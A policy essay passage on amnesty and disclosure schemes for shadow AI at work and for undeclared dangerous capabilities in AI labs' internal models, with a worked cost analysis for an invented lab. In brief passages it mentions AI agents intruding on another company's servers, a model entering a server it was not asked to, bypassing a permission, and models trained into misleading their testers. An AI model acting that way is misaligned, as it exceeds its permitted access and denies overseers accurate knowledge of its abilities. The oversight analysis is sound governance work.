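Some of the engineers may have overlooked the AI label, which was part of a short message beside the code. Most of the researchers also work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. More importantly for an amnesty, the label didn't suggest that anyone had broken a rule, whereas an employee who discloses shadow AI also admits to breaking one.

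The programmer studies suggest that people lose less trust in AI users as AI use becomes normal. But Schilke and Reimann found that even participants who frequently used AI themselves trusted other AI users less. The results may differ because people care less about human effort in code than in grading or design. If the programmer studies are right, an amnesty will be least effective where staff are most ashamed of using AI, and those are probably the workplaces with the most hidden use.

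### Offering something better than silence

An employer has an advantage over an AI regulator because it can give people something they want in return for disclosure. A regulator can waive a lab's fine, but it can't offer the lab a better model to replace the one it is hiding. An employer can replace a free chatbot with an approved tool that is more capable, has access to the company's files and protects its data. If an employee wants that tool enough to accept the embarrassment of disclosing, they have a reason to come forward even if nobody would have caught them.

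KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025) recommends a menu of approved tools for different jobs, and Almassian recommends a fast approval process for popular tools. Both make sense because people won't wait three months for permission to use something they can open in a browser today.

But if everyone gets the approved tool, an employee can leave the disclosure forms to colleagues and still get it. One person's form might decide whether the company buys the tool in a team of five, but it hardly matters among 50,000 employees. Giving earlier access to people who disclose would restore some of the incentive.

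Providing an approved tool also does not reveal past leaks. An employee who once pasted a client's contract into a public chatbot can switch to the new tool without ever mentioning the leak, much like a taxpayer making a quiet disclosure. The switch would reduce the employer's risk from then on, but the client would never find out that its contract had been exposed.

Not everyone switches to the approved tool. A Gartner analyst quoted by Dynamic Business says 88% of employees with access to their company's AI also use personal tools for work. Those who used both were 1.7 times as likely to report saving significant time as those who used only the company's. Many employees will therefore keep using shadow AI if the approved tool is slower or more restricted than the free one.

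The offer gives employees the least reason to disclose the riskiest uses. The colleague who uses AI for advertising slogans can expect approval, while the recruiter can expect to lose her tool and return to reading every application herself. She has good reason to keep quiet unless the company can offer her a safe way to speed up the work, such as a system that summarizes applications without ranking them and keeps the data inside the company.

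## Getting undeclared capabilities and internal deployments disclosed

Shadow AI leaves a record with an outside vendor, but a lab that uses its own unreleased model has no outside vendor. Internal deployments are therefore harder to bring to light than shadow AI, and usually harder than incidents too. The same is true of capabilities that a lab notices in its unreleased models.

### Why outsiders rarely hear about them

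Many incidents have a victim who can notice them, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents were on its servers. A model that could break into a company but hasn't yet done so gives nobody a reason to complain. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that outsiders can learn about a released model whether or not its developer cooperates, because users report problems, researchers test it and competitors study it. None of this happens with a model that stays inside the company. An internal model may also be more dangerous than the public version. Companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and they may let a model read private code, change experimental code or start training runs.

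In most places a lab has no duty to say what an unreleased model can do, so it breaks no rule by staying silent and gains nothing from a promise of leniency. Disclosure can also seriously hurt a lab's competitive position, because rivals learn from the announcement that a new ability is possible. In Ding's model, the labs that are furthest ahead have the most to lose from this.

A lab can also avoid finding out what its models can do. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company required to report only the risk assessments it happens to carry out has a reason to skip them or do them less rigorously. Even honest testing can miss an ability, since training can reward models for misleading their testers, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026).

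A lab also has no obvious day on which to declare an internal model, because the model has no public release date and keeps changing as staff train it further and connect it to new tools. If a model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks starts at 10% and rises by two percentage points a week, it reaches 62% in six months, though the lab would not have called any single week's change important.

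### What labs have to report about internal use

California and the EU already require some reporting on internal use, and New York and Illinois have passed laws that will require it from 2027. The table compares California's SB 53, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), and the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Kwon and Casper report that New York's provisions are nearly identical to California's.

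| | California | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the lab reports | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | Its full safety framework. A detailed report on a model is due when the model goes on the market |
| How often | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the lab sets | The same, with updates agreed with the agency | Within five business days of confirming the framework or an update |
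| To whom | The Office of Emergency Services | The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | The EU's AI Office |
| Who else may see it | Only staff with a specific need to know. The clause on passing reports to other authorities covers incident and employee reports, not these summaries | The same, but the clause covers only incident reports | The AI Office keeps it confidential. The EU can agree to share information with other countries |
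| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million under the AI Act, whichever is higher |

The state laws require a lab to summarize "any" assessment it makes of its internal use, so a lab that makes none has nothing to summarize. Its published safety framework must still describe how it assesses and manages the risk of internal use, but the lab writes that framework itself. The framework must also describe how the lab reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper note that neither California nor New York defines that term.

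The summaries also cover only catastrophic risk, so a lab could decide in good faith that its model's hacking ability falls below that threshold and not disclose it.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to manage risks and lets the government check what they say. But California has hardly any way to check what companies say about internal use. The state receives summaries rather than test results, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way of verifying them. Illinois will do better from 2028, when large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to all the material it reasonably needs. The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, so it will be in force for a year before audits are required.

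Few people will see what the states collect. California's annual reports to its legislature will cover critical safety incidents but not the summaries of internal use, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Arnold and Llerena call it confusing that some state laws restrict the sharing of internal-use reports. They say these reports are perhaps the most likely source of information that matters to national security, and that the federal government is far better able to act on it than an emergency agency in Illinois.

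The EU's code requires something closer to a declaration of capabilities. Companies that sign it sort dangerous abilities into risk tiers and estimate in their frameworks when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. A lab that forecast a dangerous hacking ability for 2029 and found it in 2027 would have to correct the forecast. Signatories must also run lighter tests throughout a model's development, at points they choose, such as after a given amount of training, which makes it harder to remain deliberately ignorant of what the model can do. But Kwon and Casper observe that the AI Office receives the detailed results only with the report companies submit when they put a model on the market.

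Whether the AI Act applies to internal deployment at all is also an open question, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Kwon and Casper think most internal use in the EU would count, because the act's preamble treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. If they are right, the detailed report should arguably be due for internal models too, although they assume it isn't. A lab that uses its model only in San Francisco could also argue that the act doesn't apply.

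OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, according to Zaheed Kara's GovAI policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026). The breach involved both a released and an unreleased model, so the notice doesn't show whether OpenAI thinks it must report on a model it has never sold.

### The 2024 proposal and what came after it

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) gave the fullest account of declaring capabilities, as distinct from incidents, in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. They adapted the way security researchers report software flaws. "Finders", such as labs and independent researchers, would send evidence of a dangerous ability to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass the important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to act on them, before the public heard.

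In one example, a lab finds an offensive hacking ability in a model before release and reports it. The government and the lab then use the model to find and repair weaknesses in power grids and similar systems. Besides amnesty, the lab would get help making its model safer to release.

The proposal built on a 2023 executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to strengthen that duty and appoint the coordinator. Instead, President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no single system replaced it.

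Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, can voluntarily disclose some capabilities to one another. Its information-sharing agreement includes "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons or advanced hacking. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the signatories, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details of the agreement's use unclear. The forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. A lab with a technical lead also has a reason not to disclose through the forum, because the other members are the competitors from whom it most wants to keep the secret.

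The White House has not published its framework for overseeing the most powerful models. Mills reports that officials showed the final version to companies in early August 2026 and didn't let them photograph it. That version contained no process for public incident reporting. The December memo encourages companies to report vulnerabilities and incidents, so it probably doesn't cover a suspected ability that has harmed nobody. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that in July Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose full title includes "Independent Evaluation, and Reporting".

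### Raising the chance of detection

Regulators in some other industries get information without waiting for companies to volunteer it. Kwon and Casper cite US nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies, which must submit trial plans before testing. An AI regulator with the power to demand code or test results still has to know that there is something to ask for. New York and Illinois will at least have registers of large developers, but these will identify the companies and not their models.

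Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab, are the closest thing to resident inspectors. Anthropic let them in in October 2026, and OpenAI followed in November. They can come across a model that nobody outside the lab would know to ask about and run tests that the lab might prefer not to have run.

Both labs limit what the evaluators may publish. Some limit is reasonable, because an evaluator will see trade secrets and perhaps instructions for an attack. But the existence of an unannounced model is also confidential, so a lab with a broad right to remove confidential information could keep the model secret. Limits on publication would matter much less if the agreements let evaluators report privately to a regulator. Evaluators also have a reason to be cautious, because the arrangement is voluntary and the lab can decline to renew it.

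Logs let people find later what they missed at the time. The EU code's drafters explain that information about what led to an incident is often dispersed and may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company notices the incident. Evidence about a capability can be scattered and lost in the same way. The best evidence that a lab suspected its model could hack may be a record of the model bypassing a permission once and of two engineers discussing it.

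Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance each year that an auditor, court or regulator will examine a lab's old records. The chance that anybody sees a given record is 10% if the lab deletes it after one year, but about 41% if the lab must keep it for five. GovAI recommends that the law specify what data labs must preserve. Long retention costs money and gives plaintiffs more to search, so labs are unlikely to adopt it unless their rivals must do the same.

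### Proposals to make reporting worthwhile

GovAI's brief also recommends piloting safe harbor arrangements to encourage candid, early reports. A pilot makes sense because nobody knows which protections would persuade labs to report. The brief's other recommendations are to extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, require independent investigations of serious cases, make it easier to trace agents to their developers, and ensure that labs fix failures and share the lessons. But the brief is about incidents and near misses, so it doesn't cover a model that has only shown signs of a dangerous ability.

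Wei and Heim distinguish hazards, situations, near misses and harm events. A hacking ability in an isolated model is a hazard. Exposing the model to the internet creates a situation in which the hazard could lead to an incident. Most AI reporting rules apply only once there has been a near miss or actual harm, but a scheme for undeclared capabilities has to apply from the hazard stage.

That distinction is one of seven dimensions in their framework for designing a reporting system. They based the framework on the literature and on systems in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides.

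| Dimension | The options | A suitable choice for undeclared capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Labs and their evaluators, to an office that can't fine them |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the risk has materialized | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Hazard |
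| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens afterwards | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Private warnings to those at risk, and audits |

Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. A company won't volunteer its mistakes to an agency that fines it for them. They suggest a separate system for each goal. For undeclared capabilities, this means one office should receive the declarations and another should punish labs that hide capabilities.

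Regular reports would remove some of the danger in coming forward. Anyone who hears that a lab has filed a special report knows it has found something, but they can't infer this from a report that every lab files every three months. Arnold and Llerena favor periodic reporting for internal models, and would let companies combine and anonymize some of their reports so that no company suffers for looking hard for problems. Anonymity offers limited protection when there are only a few labs. Arnold and Llerena also insist on minimum standards for the underlying assessments, because otherwise a lab could still avoid reporting by avoiding tests.

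A refundable deposit could also give developers a financial reason to disclose. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that developers pay money in when they join a reporting scheme and get it back gradually as long as they take part in good faith. A lab with $100 million on deposit would risk losing some of it by hiding a capability, even if no statute required the lab to declare one. But a lab that wants to keep something hidden can decline to join.

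*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the labs, that would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research. Since every member would help pay for the others' accidents, each would want to know what dangerous models the others were running. An insurer can also ask about such models before it offers cover, and may refuse to pay for a risk that the customer concealed. Peer review would work less well for capabilities than for incidents because the reviewers would be rivals, so independent staff at the insurer would have to read the sensitive parts of the disclosures.

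### A 90-day amnesty for an invented lab

Suppose a lab called Alder has used an unreleased model for five months. About 400 Alder engineers rely on it to write code. In the third month the model got into a test server that nobody had asked it to enter, and two engineers now suspect that it could break into well-defended networks without help. Alder has not tested this and has told nobody outside the lab. The lab, its model and all the figures below are invented.

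Alder has probably broken no law. It has made no assessment, so it has none to summarize. An amnesty alone would therefore offer it almost nothing. Congress would first have to create a duty to declare dangerous abilities in internal models, and could then give labs 90 days to declare what they already had. The terms might be these:

1. **Cut-off date:** The duty and the amnesty both begin on March 1, 2027, the day they become public. The amnesty covers abilities that a lab knew of or suspected before that day, and it closes at the end of May 29. Labs must declare anything they discover later within 30 days.
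2. **Recipient:** A federal coordinator receives the declarations. It has technical staff and no power to fine anyone.
3. **Contents:** Every large developer files a return, even if it has nothing to declare. The return lists each powerful model in internal use, when that use began and what the model can reach. For each ability on a fixed list, the lab answers that it has tested for it, suspects it, or has not looked. A lab that reports a suspicion gets 60 more days to test it.
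4. **What the government waives:** The lab pays no federal or state penalty for having failed to report the ability or having understated it in earlier filings. Nobody can use the declaration as evidence against the lab in court, though they can use evidence from other sources.
5. **Exclusions:** The amnesty doesn't cover harm to others, crimes, false returns, destroyed logs, or abilities about which the government already had specific evidence. A lab also loses protection if it keeps using the model without the safeguards it has agreed to. An ability doesn't lose protection for being dangerous.
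6. **Checks:** Labs must preserve all relevant logs from March 1. A senior executive signs the return, and outside evaluators test one in four of the listed models, chosen at random. Two officials must approve the safeguards.
7. **Penalty afterwards:** A lab that hid an ability pays 3% of its worldwide revenue. One that comes forward late but before anyone finds out pays a tenth of that in the first three months, and more in each later quarter.

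The last exclusion differs from EPA's policy, which denies leniency for violations that could have caused serious harm. The rule on safeguards is meant to prevent a repeat of what happened at Southwest, which disclosed its missed inspections but kept flying the planes.

### How three labs would respond

Alder would lose a lead worth $300 million if its rivals learned what its model can do. Testing and safeguards would cost another $10 million, so a public declaration would cost $310 million. A confidential declaration with a 10% chance of a leak would cost $40 million on average. If somebody exposes Alder, it loses its lead and another $50 million in business, and pays whatever penalty applies. A penalty of 3% of its $20 billion revenue would be $600 million.

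| Type of declaration | Penalty for silence | Chance of detection | Cost of declaring | Average cost of silence | Does Alder declare? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | None | 5% | $310 million | $17.5 million | No |
| Public | $600 million | 15% | $310 million | $142.5 million | No |
| Confidential | None | 5% | $40 million | $17.5 million | No |
| Confidential | $600 million | 5% | $40 million | $47.5 million | Yes, but only just |
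| Confidential | None | 15% | $40 million | $52.5 million | Yes |
| Confidential | $600 million | 15% | $40 million | $142.5 million | Yes |

On these figures, confidentiality does more than anything else to encourage disclosure. A heavy penalty can't make Alder publish its secret, but a modest penalty or a somewhat better chance of detection would be enough to make it disclose through a confidential channel. At a 5% chance of detection, California's maximum fine of $1 million would add $50,000 to the average cost of silence.

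If Alder is candid, it reports its suspicion in March and tests the model by summer. If the tests confirm that the model can break into networks through flaws in common software, the coordinator arranges for the software's makers to fix the flaws, and Alder keeps using the model on an isolated network. If the tests find nothing, Alder has spent $10 million but owes no penalty for the false alarm.

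The coordinator could easily undo this result by demanding too much. Suppose every lab that declared such an ability had to stop using the model for three months, which would cost Alder $200 million. Declaring would then cost Alder $240 million in total, while staying silent would cost it $172.5 million on average at a 15% chance of detection, even if it faced the same pause when caught. Unless the danger is urgent, the coordinator should start with safeguards that let the work continue.

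A second lab declares only trivia. It reports that its model writes persuasive emails and answers "not tested" for hacking, although its staff have the same suspicion as Alder's. The waiver covers only what the lab declares, and the false answer is itself a violation, though in an ordinary voluntary scheme the report would look like cooperation. Random tests could also expose the lab. If evaluators test one model in four and find a hidden ability 80% of the time, they have a 20% chance of catching it. An independent 15% chance of exposure from other sources raises the total to 32%. Hiding the ability would then cost a lab of Alder's size an average of $304 million.

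The lab could avoid the tests by leaving the model off its list. To guard against that, the coordinator could ask how the lab had used its computing power. Training a new frontier model takes so much that an unlisted one might leave a visible gap in the lab's account. This check would not reveal a modified copy of a listed model, because making one takes much less computing power. Kwon and Casper warn that internal models multiply through such copies.

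The third lab wants to keep its dangerous abilities secret. It can't file nothing, because the state registers show who owes a return, so it falsely reports that it has none to declare. Only five people know the report is false, and the lab's managers put the chance of exposure at 3%. At that chance, the expected cost of secrecy is $28.5 million, less than the $40 million cost of declaring, so the amnesty fails to get the lab to declare.

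A lab that stays silent at first can still declare late for a reduced penalty. Suppose embedded evaluators arrive in July and the managers raise their estimate of the chance of being caught to 25%. Silence now costs $237.5 million on average, while a late declaration costs $100 million, including the reduced penalty of $60 million, so the lab comes forward. Without the discount, declaring late would have cost $640 million, and the lab would have kept quiet. The discount gives labs some reason to wait and see, as tax evaders do, so the first late penalty can't be too small.

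### Three objections

An amnesty could encourage labs to hide deployments, though the risk is smaller than with taxes because most labs would have had no earlier duty to disclose. Labs might rush to deploy models before a deadline they could foresee, so the cut-off is the day the offer becomes public. They might also expect another amnesty, as taxpayers in Argentina learned to do. The rising penalty for late declarations discourages waiting, but a legislature cannot stop its successors from offering generous terms.

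A flood of minor reports is a more practical worry. O'Brien and colleagues found wide agreement among the experts they interviewed that definitions of dangerous capabilities are too vague. Vague terms could lead labs to report everything for fear of liability, or to hold back reports that might fall outside the legal protection. O'Brien and colleagues cite the problems of the US hotline for reports of child sexual abuse material as a warning. But ten labs with eight internal models each and a list of ten abilities would produce 800 answers, which a coordinator with a small office could read in a few weeks. There would be a flood if the scheme also collected every odd thing an agent did, but labs could send those in a quarterly summary.

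The hardest objection is that the government might fail to protect the information or might exploit it. A list of which labs have which dangerous models would be valuable to foreign spies, and one leak could destroy the labs' trust. Intelligence agencies might also want to use a newly declared hacking ability themselves, which would give them a reason to leave the flaws it relies on unrepaired.

The coordinator can reduce the first risk by collecting less. It needs to know that a model can break into networks, but it doesn't need the model or the instructions for an attack. Illinois will let labs require auditors to work on site and limit the notes they take, and the coordinator's staff could accept similar rules. Details of a flaw could go straight to the company that can fix it.

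Congress could also forbid the government from using declarations to carry out attacks, but outsiders would struggle to check whether secret agencies obeyed. A lab that distrusts the government might reasonably count this as a reason not to declare. Keeping the information from the government is also dangerous, because the software's makers would then depend on the lab to warn them.
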